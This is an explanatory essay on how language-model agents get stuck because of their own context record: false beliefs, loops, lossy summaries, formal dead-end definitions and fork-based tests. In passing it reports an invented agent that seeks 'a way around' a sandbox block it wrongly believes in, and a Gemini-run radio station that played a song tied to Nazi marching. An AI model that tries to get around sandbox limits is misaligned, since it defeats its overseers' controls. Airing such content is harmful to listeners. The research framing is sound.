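# When a language-model agent is stuck because of its own context

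## How a language-model agent can be stopped by its own record

A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly on one task. The model writes an action, such as a command that opens a file. The program carries out the action and adds the output to the text that the model reads before it writes the next action. Such agents can write and repair software, search the web, query databases or play games. A single run can take hundreds of steps.

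The record that builds up as an agent works lets it use what it has already found out, but can also stop it from finishing a task that is still solvable. If an early line in the record is wrong, most of the record consists of failed attempts, or the record has grown very long, the model may keep choosing useless actions, even though the same model would finish quickly if started afresh on the same files. From outside, this looks much like a task that is too hard for the model, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how the record builds up.

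### The agent loop

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent has two parts, a language model and a *harness*. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a sampling procedure draws one. The model cannot open a file or run a test itself. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs the commands the model outputs, and determines what stays in the record. The *context* is all the text the model receives when it generates its next action.

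*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness first sends the model a list containing general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, a message about what the sandbox (the restricted environment for commands) permits, the current directory, and finally the user's request. If the model asks for a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file, the harness runs it, adds the request and its output to the end of the list, and sends the longer list back. This repeats until the model answers the user, which ends the turn. The harness also appends the reasoning that the model produced before each call, so the record contains both the computer's output and the model's interpretation of it.

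Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the same cycle in symbols. At step $t$ the harness assembles a context $C_t$ from the instructions, the goal and the transcript so far. The *policy* $\pi$, which here means the model's weights together with its sampling settings, gives a probability to each action in that context, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid C_t)$. The environment runs the action and returns an observation $o_t$. Then

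$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

where $\oplus$ means "append to the end". Almost every agent framework, Gumaan observes, implements this line literally: the harness copies the action into the transcript word for word, whether it worked or not, and puts the output behind it.

Nothing in that equation removes or corrects a line, and engineers have a financial reason to keep it that way. Bolin points out that in Codex the old input is always an exact prefix of the new one, so the provider can reuse its computation for the old input and process only what was added. An edit near the top would force the provider to recompute everything after it. When a setting changes during a run, Codex therefore tries to append a message about the change and leave the earlier message as it was. By default, a mistaken remark also stays in the context, and any correction is added after it.

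### Why the record is all the model has

The model's weights do not change during a run, and it keeps no private memory between steps. When it picks its fiftieth action, it knows about earlier steps, including its own thoughts, only through the text the harness gives it. Codex, for example, resends the whole history with every request. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response instead, but Codex does not use it, mainly so that every request is self-contained. Memory does not carry over between sessions either. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, says that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

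The policy $\pi(a_t \mid C_t)$ depends only on the context, so the *world state* (the files, databases or web pages outside the context that bear on the task) affects the next action only through observations that have entered $C_t$. If a file changes and no command reads it, the probabilities of the next actions do not change. Two runs with identical files can also behave differently because their contexts differ.

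The context also differs from a full log of the run. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the two separate. An append-only session log holds everything that happened, and the harness selects from or transforms that log to produce what the model receives. A fact can therefore be in the log without the model having access to it.

### An invented example

In this invented case, a coding agent has to make a small web service's test pass. The service does not start because the name of a setting is misspelled in its configuration file. The agent reads code for eleven steps. At step 12, it launches the service in the background, with the service's messages going to a log file, and tries to connect on port 8080, where the service should listen. It gets "connection refused", the usual response when no program is listening there. The model writes, "The sandbox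 blocks port 8080. I need a way around this."

Nothing blocks the port. Over the next 40 steps the agent looks for firewall rules, sets up a forwarding program, and builds a stand-in for the service in a temporary directory, then deletes it. It also moves the service to port 8081 with a command-line option. The service crashes there too, the connection fails in the same way, and the model writes that the sandbox seems to block every port. At step 52 the harness reaches its step limit and ends the run. The project's files are unchanged. A fresh agent would need three steps: start the service and read its error message, correct the spelling, and run the test.

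When the model chooses step 13, its context holds twelve pairs of action and observation, and one sentence in them is false. When it chooses step 52, the context holds 51 pairs, 39 of them from attempts to get around the block. Each attempt would make sense if the false sentence were true. The refused connection on port 8081 is a correct observation, but beside the sentence from step 12 it seems to confirm that sentence.

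Agents do behave in roughly this way, though the evidence covers only parts of the account. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a diagnosis of failures in long agent runs, includes a category for false assumptions. It interprets these failures as a result of long tasks encouraging agents to commit early to an unstated assumption and reuse it over many steps, so that their reasoning stays consistent with itself while drifting from the facts. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measured the beliefs of embodied agents, which act through a body in a physical or simulated space. It tested an agent's belief about one fact before an action, after the action but before its result, and again after the result. The agents initially leaned neither way. After acting, they held a strong but wrong belief, which the result changed only slightly and did not correct. The paper calls this *belief inertia*.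 The measurement covers a single step, so it helps explain how the remark at step 12 could survive its first contrary evidence but provides little evidence about the forty steps after it.

### Shortening, clearing and saving the record

A harness cannot keep adding to the context indefinitely, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for one request, including the model's output. Performance tends to suffer well before that limit. Anthropic's guide uses the term *context rot* for the decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the context grows. It describes the decline as gradual and present in all models, though steeper in some than in others.

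*Compaction* replaces older parts of the context with a summary so that the same run can continue. Codex does this automatically when the token count passes a threshold. In an early version, the model wrote the summary in plain words. The current version returns a list that includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation. Users cannot read this item, so they cannot check it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details but drops redundant tool output. The new context contains this summary and the five most recently opened files.

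If the harness in the example compacted at step 40, it would probably drop "connection refused", which is old tool output, and keep "the sandbox blocks all ports", which looks like a finding. The model would then have its conclusion without the one piece of evidence that might have led it to doubt it. *Tool-result clearing*, a milder technique, has the same weakness. Anthropic's developer documentation defines it as dropping old results that the agent could fetch again while keeping the record that the call took place. This would also leave the model's own sentence about the ports in place. Anthropic says it stores the full session log where the harness can go back to it because it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need.

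A *context reset* discards the context and starts again from the task prompt. In an engineering post on long coding runs, Anthropic explains that compaction preserves continuity without giving the agent a clean slate, while a reset gives a clean slate but makes the next agent depend on what the previous one passed on. This information is usually passed on in a *handoff note*, a short text about what the earlier run did and what remains. Without a note, the fresh agent in the example fixes the spelling in three steps. It also loses everything the first agent learned in its first eleven steps, which matters little here but could take hours to relearn on a large project.

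If the fresh agent receives a note, the outcome depends on the note's wording. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends carrying over settled requirements separately from an execution record, which should contain raw observations: the command, its output, the state of the files, and the tests already run. The files take precedence over any earlier claim that conflicts with them. Restarting from an inaccurate summary produces what Jarmak calls "a cleaner version of the same error". For example, the note "The sandbox blocks port 8080; find another route" would send the agent back to the forwarding program, whereas "Connecting to 8080 right after launch returned 'connection refused'; nobody has read the service's log yet" would lead it to read the log.

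*Persistent notes* are text that the agent saves outside the context and reads back later, such as a to-do list or a file of lessons learned, so that the text outlasts a reset. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 spent thirty hours on a simulated island. Their context was cleared every hour, but they kept two memory files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The files grew at a roughly constant rate, and the agents rarely deleted anything. If the coding agent had saved its remark about the port to such a file at step 12, a reset at step 52 would clear the context, but the fresh agent would read the remark at its first step.

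### Three reasons for a failed run

In the example, the harness records only that the agent used 52 steps and the test still fails. Quite different causes could produce that result.

The world may no longer allow success. Suppose that at step 30 the agent had deleted the only copy of the service's source code. No agent, however capable, could then make the test pass, and a new context would change nothing. This is an *environment dead end*. Or the model may be unable to do the task from any context: it might read the service's error message every time and never work out which setting the message refers to. Then the files are fine and a stronger model might succeed, but restarting this one only repeats the failure. What happened in the example is a *context dead end*. The goal is within reach and this agent would probably get there from another context, but from the one it has it almost never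 does. (A formal definition has to fix what "almost never" means and which other contexts count, since a context that already contained the answer would make nearly any task easy.)

Each cause needs a different fix. A deleted file has to be restored from a backup, a model that can't do the task has to be replaced, and a false remark in the record requires a change to the record. To test whether the context is the cause, one can save the files as they are at step 52 and start several runs of the same model from them, some with the old context and some with a new one. If the runs with the new context succeed and those with the old context fail, the old context is the cause. If all the runs fail, the test rules out little, because either a hard task or damaged files could make every run fail.

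Real cases seldom come with that test. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long command-line tasks, compares two runs of one task. The agents had to obtain a particular release of the graphics program POV-Ray from an archive. In both runs the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, returned a web page instead of the file. A comparison model, labelled RST-SFT, kept retrying, and each retry added a full HTML error page to its transcript. It overran its context window 51 times and spent 50 of its 100 turns on placeholder replies that the harness inserted. In its closing report it correctly diagnosed the problem and named the remedy, finding another source, but it never tried this. The T1 model reached the same diagnosis, fetched the file from a mirror site and finished in 65 turns without an overrun. Its success shows that the environment was not a dead end, at least at the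 outset. Only further runs of the comparison model could show whether its own transcript kept it stuck or whether it would also have failed to switch sources from a clean start.

Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records found that many apparent failures of the model originate in the system around it. If so, blaming the model for every failed run will often be a mistake. Clearing the context after every failure can also be a mistake, because the model may be unable to do the job.

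### Four forms of the context dead end

A context can fail an agent in four ways, which later evidence bears out to different degrees.

1. *Repetition loops*: the agent issues a call that has already failed and gets the same result; in Gumaan's tests of six small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, recording a failed call made the model more likely to write that call again.
2. *Entrenched false beliefs*: a wrong statement in the context or the notes goes on steering the actions, as with the port, and in the island experiment of Cloos and colleagues performance improved when the researchers removed one such belief from an agent's memory.
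3. *Corrupted summaries*: a compaction or a handoff note leaves out a detail that the run will need, or turns a guess into a fact.
4. *Attention degraded by length*: the relevant text is there but the model makes poorer use of it as the context grows, as when an agent in *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark that varies context length, fetched only the first 100 products of a catalogue, found no match and concluded that none existed.

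One way of getting stuck can cause another. In the T1 comparison, a loop of repeated download attempts filled the window. A filling window can also cause repetition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, lists among the symptoms of a filling window that the agent retries something it had explicitly noted as a failure. A repeated call in a log could therefore occur because the earlier call in the context makes the model likely to repeat it, or because the model no longer takes its note of the failure into account, and it matters whether the repeat occurs at step 5 or step 500.

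## Defining a dead end when the agent's context is part of the state

Determining whether an agent could still have succeeded requires a definition of a dead end, because a log full of repeated calls is not enough to settle the question. Planning theory and reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) offer several definitions, but these were meant for agents whose choices depend only on the state of the world, whereas a language-model agent's choices also depend on its context.

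### Dead ends in planning and reinforcement learning

Both fields describe a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another when the agent takes a given action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

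The standard model for tasks with a goal assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, dropped that assumption because it rules out catastrophes such as a plane crashing in a storm. For a policy $\pi$, they write $P^{\pi}(s)$ for the probability of ever reaching a goal state from state $s$. The best value any policy achieves is

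$$P^*(s) = \max_{\pi} P^{\pi}(s),$$

and $s$ is a dead end if $P^*(s) = 0$. In some tasks a careful agent can avoid every dead end from the start. In others, such as climbing Everest, every policy carries some risk.

For the risky tasks, they first give a dead end a finite penalty $D$, but this can make a state from which the goal is reachable look worse than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action has cost $\epsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is $\epsilon(D+1) + (1-\epsilon)D = D + \epsilon$, which is more than the dead end's $D$. They fix this by letting the agent give up, with penalty $D$, wherever the expected cost of continuing is $D$ or more. An agent with a limited number of steps faces a similar problem, since it could in theory reach a goal that takes a thousand tries on average, but it will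 probably run out of steps first.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to intensive care. A patient is in a medical dead end if death is certain whatever treatments follow. To test for this, the paper keeps the states and treatments but changes the reward to $-1$ on the step that ends in death and 0 on every other step, with no discount for delay. The value of a policy is then minus the probability of death under it. The best value, $V_D^*(s)$, equals $-1$ exactly when no sequence of treatments offers any chance of survival. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the best value after giving treatment $a$, then $1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the patient's "maximum hope" after that treatment.

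In practice they had to estimate these values with neural networks trained on the hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis. They also had to depart from the definition. They used the median of the 25 possible treatments instead of the best, because extreme estimates based on thin data are often wrong, and they raised a red flag at $-0.25$ on the death scale, far from $-1$. They warn that a red flag is not a mathematical dead end. Nobody can check a red flag by copying the patient and trying another treatment, but a program can often copy a software agent.

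Dai's doctoral thesis, *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), defines recoverability by long-run reward instead of a goal. Let $g^*(s)$ be the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn from $s$ over unlimited time. The process is *recoverable* if $g^*$ is the same in every state. Suppose a robot can cross from one region of its world to another but never return. If the best average is 1 in the first region and 0.3 in the second, crossing permanently lowers the average reward the robot can earn. If it is 1 in both, crossing is irreversible but harmless.

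Dai also makes the notion depend on what the agent can do. A robot with only some glue cannot restore a broken glass. An operator might, and Dai models such help as an extra action, RESET, which returns the process to a fixed initial state with no reward. With RESET available, no region can trap the agent. Whether a world is recoverable can therefore depend on whether someone has provided a reset, and it matters who triggers it. RESET restores the whole state, though, while clearing an agent's context leaves the files unchanged.

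### Why a loop does not count

$P^*$, $V_D^*$ and $g^*$ all describe the best that any policy could do. In the port example, the files are unchanged and three steps would still finish the task at step 52, so $P^* = 1$. By the classical definition, the agent was never in a dead end. It might keep looking for firewall rules for a thousand steps, but that would not change the maximum over policies.

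Adding the context to the state does not by itself change which situations count as dead ends. Let the state be $(w,c)$, where $w$ is the world state and $c$ is the context. The maximum is still taken over policies that include ones that ignore $c$, so the best chance of success from $(w,c)$ is the same for every $c$, even one that contains a false sentence.

Taking the maximum over all possible policies also counts goals as reachable when no real agent could be expected to reach them. If a task needs a password that appears nowhere in the agent's environment, the goal still counts as reachable, because one of those policies happens to type the right password.

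A definition based only on $P^{\pi}$, the current policy's chance of success, would count every task that is too hard for the model as a dead end from the first step. A usable definition has to compare the agent with the best policy and with itself in a different context.

### A definition for the pair of world and context

The definition below combines the classical idea of a dead end with quantities that researchers began to measure in running agents in 2026. It does not come from any single paper.

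Let $T(w', o \mid w, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $w$ to $w'$ and returns the observation $o$, and let $u(c,a,o)$ be the context that the harness builds next, by appending or by compacting. The chance that this agent reaches the goal within $n$ more steps is

$$R_\pi^{\,n}(w,c) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid c) \sum_{w',\,o} T(w',o \mid w,a)\; R_\pi^{\,n-1}\big(w',\,u(c,a,o)\big),$$

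where the value is 1 once the world satisfies the goal, and 0 if the steps run out first. The context appears twice on the right. It sets the probabilities of the next action, and it carries over into every later context, which is how a sentence written at step 12 can still affect step 50. Below, $R_\pi(w,c)$ is this chance for the number of steps the agent has left, and $R^*(w)$ is the best chance that any policy has from $w$ in the same number of steps.

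The situation $(w,c)$ is a *context dead end* for the agent $\pi$ if three conditions hold:

1. *Reachable goal*: $R^*(w)$ is high.
2. *Stuck agent*: $R_\pi(w,c)$ is near zero.
3. *Better context*: $R_\pi(w,c')$ is high for some other context $c'$ that the harness could supply.

The better-context condition implies the reachable-goal condition. The best policy does at least as well as this agent, so $R^*(w) \geq R_\pi(w,c')$. Stating the reachable-goal condition separately is still useful because it excludes environment dead ends, where $R^*(w) = 0$ and no context can help. The implication helps in practice because nobody can compute a maximum over all policies for a real software project, but a single success from $w$, by any agent, proves that $w$ is not an environment dead end.

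Without the better-context condition, the definition would mix up bad contexts and weak models. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran two agents eight times each on the same 150 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and failed all eight runs on 28 tasks. The other used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and failed all eight on 65. On at least 37 tasks, then, the smaller model never succeeded while the larger one did at least once, so the goal was reachable. With only the first two conditions, the smaller agent would probably be in a context dead end on most of those 37 tasks before taking a single step, with nothing in its context but the task. (Eight failures do not prove that the chance is near zero; a true success rate of 20% would produce eight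 failures in a row about one time in six.)

The definition also needs to exclude any $c'$ that gives away the answer. A reasonable limit is that the harness must build $c'$ from the task prompt, the run's own observations and whatever it can read in $w$, by a rule that does not depend on knowing the answer. The bare prompt and a handoff note that lists commands and their outputs both qualify. A note by a stronger model that has looked into the problem is a doubtful case, because that model may have done the hard part of the task.

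*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of context matters at a fixed world state. The experiments freeze an agent as a pair of record and world, edit the record, and let a model continue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 started from 319 such frozen worlds, each containing a wrong value. They got 66% of the remaining items right when a note in the record gave the correct value, and 44% when the record showed that the agent had already entered the correct value. The world was the same in both cases, but the scores cover only part of a task, so they don't directly measure $R_\pi$.

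### Why "near zero" rather than zero

With ordinary sampling, a language model gives almost every action some small chance. Even after forty failed attempts to get around the imaginary firewall, the agent might open the service's log on its next step. If the definition required $R_\pi(w,c) = 0$, there would be hardly any context dead ends.

A definition of a dead end that relied on probabilities being exactly zero would give different results under different sampling settings. Many harnesses use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability. Shen and colleagues set that share to 80%. An action whose first token falls outside this group has a probability of exactly zero. Raising the share a little would make the action possible again, though hardly more likely in practice.

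The number of remaining steps also has to be part of the definition. Suppose the agent has a chance of 0.1% at each step of hitting on the right idea, and then always succeeds. Over 30 steps its chance is $1 - 0.999^{30}$, about 3%. Over 1,000 steps it is about 63%. The same agent in the same situation is stuck with a small budget and will probably succeed with a large one. (This assumes that the chance per step stays constant, which a record that keeps growing need not allow. A cruder model could sort contexts into just two kinds, clean and contaminated.)

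The threshold is a convention. Shen and colleagues measure the *prefix value* of a failed run, which is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from a given step with its own history and its remaining steps. This is $R_\pi(w,c)$ for the worlds and contexts that the run went through. Their *point of no return* is the earliest step from which they can say, with 95% confidence at each point they measure, that this chance stays below 15%. They estimate the chance from 24 continuations, and even one success is too many to meet this criterion. A threshold of 15% for "near zero" and something like 50% for "high" would do for most purposes. Some cases fall in between, and forcing them into either class would hide how the chance varies.

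### Where persistent notes belong

A notes file is part of the world state $w$, though it affects the agent only by entering $c$. If the coding agent had saved its remark about the port, the fresh context after a reset would contain it, and $R_\pi$ might be close to zero both before and after the reset. Anyone who tried only this kind of reset would wrongly conclude that the better-context condition fails and that the model cannot do the task, when the notes caused the failure.

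The harness could also supply a context without the notes, so that context belongs in the set of possible $c'$ and a fair test has to try it. Leaving the notes out of the prompt may not be enough, because an agent that lists the directory can find the file and open it. The tester has to move the file away, which changes the world state, but in a part that the goal test normally ignores.

*StateWise* (2026), a study of how to repair such stored records, resets the conversation and the workspace between tasks but keeps the persistent store. The defects it covers include records that were wrong when the agent saved them, records that have gone stale, and records that hold only in another setting. A stale record is an awkward case for the pair $(w,c)$, because it was true when the agent wrote it and became false when the world changed.

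### Testing for a context dead end by forking

*Forked continuations* are runs started from the same saved world state, as in the test sketched earlier for the port example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester starts 40 runs of the same model from the files at step 52, each with 30 more steps. Twenty receive the old context of 51 action-observation pairs, including the false sentence, and the other twenty receive only the task prompt. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the true success rates that fit each count.

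| Old context | Fresh context | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 (0–16%) | 17 of 20 (64–95%) | A context dead end |
| 0 of 20 (0–16%) | 0 of 20 (0–16%) | A damaged world, or a model that cannot do the task from the bare prompt |
| 16 of 20 (58–92%) | 17 of 20 (64–95%) | The agent was not stuck; it had bad luck or too few steps |
| 0 of 20 (0–16%) | 5 of 20 (11–47%) | The old context probably hurts, and the model is weak at the task anyway |
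| 12 of 20 (39–78%) | 3 of 20 (5–36%) | The record helps, and clearing it would throw away useful findings |

Twenty runs on each side are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If the context made no difference, a split of 0 successes against 17 would occur about once in 78 million tests. A split of 0 against 5 would occur in that direction about once in 42 tests, so a tester who forks a few hundred failed runs would see it several times by chance. Twenty runs also can't establish that the chance of success is very low. The one-sided 95% bound that Shen and colleagues use is 12% after 0 successes in 20 and 20% after 1 success, which is above their threshold.

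When both sides score zero, the next experiment depends on which explanation the tester wants to rule out. If a stronger model succeeds from the saved files, the task could still be completed from them. If the original model succeeds from the files as they were at step 1 but not as they were at step 52, the damage is in the files. The bare prompt may also have been the wrong context to test. On a large project, a fresh agent might spend all 30 steps relearning what the old one knew, while an agent with a good handoff note would finish. The better-context condition is met if the agent succeeds with any allowed context, so failure with the bare prompt alone doesn't rule it out.

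*DiagEval* (2026) uses agents to test software through its graphical interface. It looks for a fork point in a failed run from which alternative continuations can separate agent failure from environment failure. That distinction is the right one for finding software bugs, but it counts both context dead ends and weak models as agent failure, though clearing the context helps only with context dead ends.

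Shen and colleagues forked 47 failed runs of the larger agent into 15,576 continuations, all of which kept the run's own context. They compared these with fresh runs that were given only the steps that would be left and started from the original files and an empty history. In a check with 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, against 26% for continuing. Because a restart resets both the files and the context, one cannot tell from these figures alone which of the two was holding the agent back.

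Other results in the same study also suggest that the context was the problem. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest fall in the chance of success came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In 81% of runs, the step with the largest fall was a read, such as opening a file or searching for a name. Reading doesn't change the project, so a fall at that step must come from what the read added to the agent's record or from having one fewer step left. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because reads made up 75% of all steps and the method found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. It still suggests that many of these agents went wrong while the project was intact.

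The study's 240 restarts began at points where the estimates favoured restarting. The predicted success rate was 45%, but the actual rate was 39%. Selecting the points with the best estimates picks some that looked good only by chance. A tester who forks many failed runs and reports the widest gaps will overstate them for the same reason, unless they confirm each gap with fresh continuations.

### Finding the part of the context that matters

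The fork in the port example changes everything in the context at once: the false sentence, the 39 failed attempts, the length, and the useful reading from steps 1 to 11. If the fresh runs succeed, the old context is to blame, but the tester does not know which part of it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe four kinds of edit that help to narrow this down, all made while the world stays frozen:

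- *Healed history* repairs the error in place. The tester replaces "the sandbox blocks port 8080" with "the connection failed, cause unknown".
- *Provenance swap* keeps the words and changes their apparent source, so that the same sentence comes from the user or a tool instead of the model itself.
- *Length-matched history* replaces the failed attempts with harmless text of the same length, which separates the effect of length from the effect of content.
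- *Counterfactual injection* works in the other direction and inserts the false sentence into a clean context, to see whether it is enough to stop the agent.

It takes less compute to look only at the next action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that tunes how a harness manages context. The paper keeps everything up to one decision fixed, edits what the model reads at that point, and compares the actions the model then samples. In the port example, this could show that the model opens the log far more often without the false sentence, but not that the run then succeeds, since the agent might misread the log.

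All of these tests rely on the saved world being the same as the original, which is hard to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that only the restoring could cause differences. Snapshots with identical hashes (short fingerprints of the data) behaved identically to one another in all 24 cases, but they departed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided which calls failed, and saving that too removed every difference. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, so they advise running the unedited history from the restored state and checking it against the live run.

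The final score was the same in every case, so the fault was harmless for that script, but the study did not measure whether it would affect a model. A larger gap could easily arise in the port example, where the agent left a forwarding program running in the background. If the tester saves only the files, that program is lost, and the runs with the old context read a record of a process that no longer exists. Some of their failures would then come from the incomplete restore. Shen and colleagues guarded against such mismatches by re-running every recorded command and comparing each output with the original. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs. The rest printed values that change between executions, so the method is of little use for tasks of that kind.

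### Other ways of dividing the state

With the world and the context separate, either one can be reset, or both. A context reset replaces $c$ and keeps $w$. Rollback in *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing the state of agents, restores the environment to an earlier version but does not rewind the context, so the agent still knows about its failed attempts. This helps after a bad edit but not in the port example, where the files never changed and the false sentence would stay in the context. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, saves the file system and the matching context after each turn and restores them together. It deliberately rules out mismatched pairs, since each continuation has to start from a context that describes its own world.

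In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) split the agent's state in two, much like $(w,c)$. The *epistemic state* is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information, and the *world state* is whatever its actions have changed outside. They study how hard it is to adapt when a user changes a request halfway through a run. For the world state, this depends on the actions already taken. Reading a file changes nothing, creating a file can be undone, a sent email can at best be followed by a correction, and a settled payment is final. They describe the epistemic state as "always rollbackable via context truncation" and conclude that it is "never the bottleneck".

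This is mechanically correct, because a harness can always cut a text short, but it does not rule out an agent being stopped by its epistemic state. Something has to notice that the context needs cutting and find the right place to cut. In their algorithm, a new instruction from the user triggers the cut, so an agent that has misled itself carries on if no one intervenes. Cutting back to step 11 also does nothing about a note that the agent saved to disk at step 12. Their split leaves out the steps already spent, which they set aside as sunk costs, although an agent that returns to step 11 with three steps left may be as stuck as before. They also class actions such as reading a file as needing no undoing, but Shen and colleagues most often found the largest fall in the chance of success at actions of this kind. The experiments, mainly on DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, test changes of mind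 by the user, so they provide no evidence either way about agents that get stuck because of their own record.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, divide the state into six parts: the operational state, the versions of the files or documents the agent works on, the claims it has retained, its execution history, the saved checkpoints, and the records of which checks have passed. This is the only one of the three schemes with a separate part for retained claims, so it can represent a note that contradicts the current version of a file. They list repeated action without validated progress among the situations in which a system should consider recovery, which fits the port example well.

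They call a system recoverable if it picks a starting point that the available evidence supports and an action that the rules allow, or stops when the rules require it. But this definition doesn't depend on the chance of success, so a decision can be correct in this sense and the run can still fail. For the agent at step 52, such a system could correctly choose "replan" and let the same model make a new plan from the same context, which still contains the false sentence. The six parts include the history but not the model's policy or the text that the harness shows the model, and $R_\pi$ depends on both.

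Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, study agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They split each environment state into an observed part, which is what the screen shows, and a hidden part, such as a configuration file that changed without any visible sign. The agent's own history is an input to its policy but is not part of the state. (They write $h_t$ for the hidden part, while Shen and colleagues use the same symbol for the agent's history.)

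This suits their purpose, which is to test whether an agent has restored its computer to an earlier condition. They replay the original actions from the restored state and check whether the task still succeeds. Because the actions are fixed in advance, the result doesn't depend on what the agent would have chosen. An agent that restored every file perfectly but kept a false belief in its context would pass, and might then make the same mistake again.

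Their own results hint that the missing part matters. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B tried to undo its mistakes during ordinary tasks. Without any recovery step, it solved 39.4% of the tasks. It solved 44.3% when the recovery step received the history only up to the point it was meant to return to, 40.5% with the full history, including the mistakes, and 40.2% with no history. These averages over three runs vary by one or two points, so the differences are modest. But the model and tasks stayed the same, and the main thing that changed was how much of the history the model received.

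## Reports from running agents: false beliefs, corrupted summaries and early stopping

Much of the published evidence about stuck agents consists of single cases, with no forked run for comparison. A case shows that a failure can happen in a real run with a complete harness around the model. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because people share funny or alarming runs and leave out the dull ones, and it doesn't isolate a cause without a fork.

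In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) calls this the "N = 1" problem. His company, Andon Labs, lets agents run real shops, a café and radio stations. One station, run by Gemini, granted a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marching. To find out how likely that was, the company copied the station with its real history and simulated what came next, 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. A test for a context dead end would instead keep the model the same and change the history.

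### A search for an item that was not in the game

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a livestream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the Game Boy game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the harness and kept changing it during the first run. The model completed the game in that run on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours.

The harness translated the game's state into text for the model and stored each action in the context. Every 100 turns it replaced the stored actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the accumulated summaries. The model also kept a list of three main goals and several lesser ones, which it could change at any time. Every 25 turns a second instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations.

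In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants a special item called TEA, which Pokémon Blue does not contain. On several occasions the model acted as if it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to hand it over.

Google uses the term *context poisoning* for the worst form of this, in which misinformation about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary. The model then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals, and the misinformation can take a very long time to undo. In one example, the model planned to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move.

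Google also attributes the "black-out" strategy to poisoned contexts. When every Pokémon in the player's party has fainted, the game moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and takes half of their money. The agent deliberately let its whole party faint instead of trying to walk out of the area it was in. The error in its context therefore harmed its position in the game, although losing half the money does not make the game unwinnable.

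### How a false goal keeps itself alive

The way the harness handled text is enough to explain why such an error lasts:

1. The model writes "find the TEA" into its goal list. The idea comes from its training, which included text about the remakes.
2. The harness shows the model its goals again on later turns. They stand beside facts read from the game's memory, and nothing marks this one as a guess, so searching becomes the likely next action.
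3. The search finds nothing. Given the goal, an empty room suggests that the TEA is in some other room, and the model goes there.
4. Within 100 turns the model's actions give way to a summary. A summary of a search naturally mentions what the search is for, so the context now contains the false claim twice, while the record of how the search went is mostly gone.
5. Guidance Gemini reads the same goals and summaries. It may well advise a better search for the TEA, and Google does name this second instance as one source of the fixations.

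A false goal from turn 150 could appear in eight summaries by turn 900, and each copy makes the others look more credible. If the model corrects the goal list but leaves the summaries unchanged, it may read one of them later and put the goal back.

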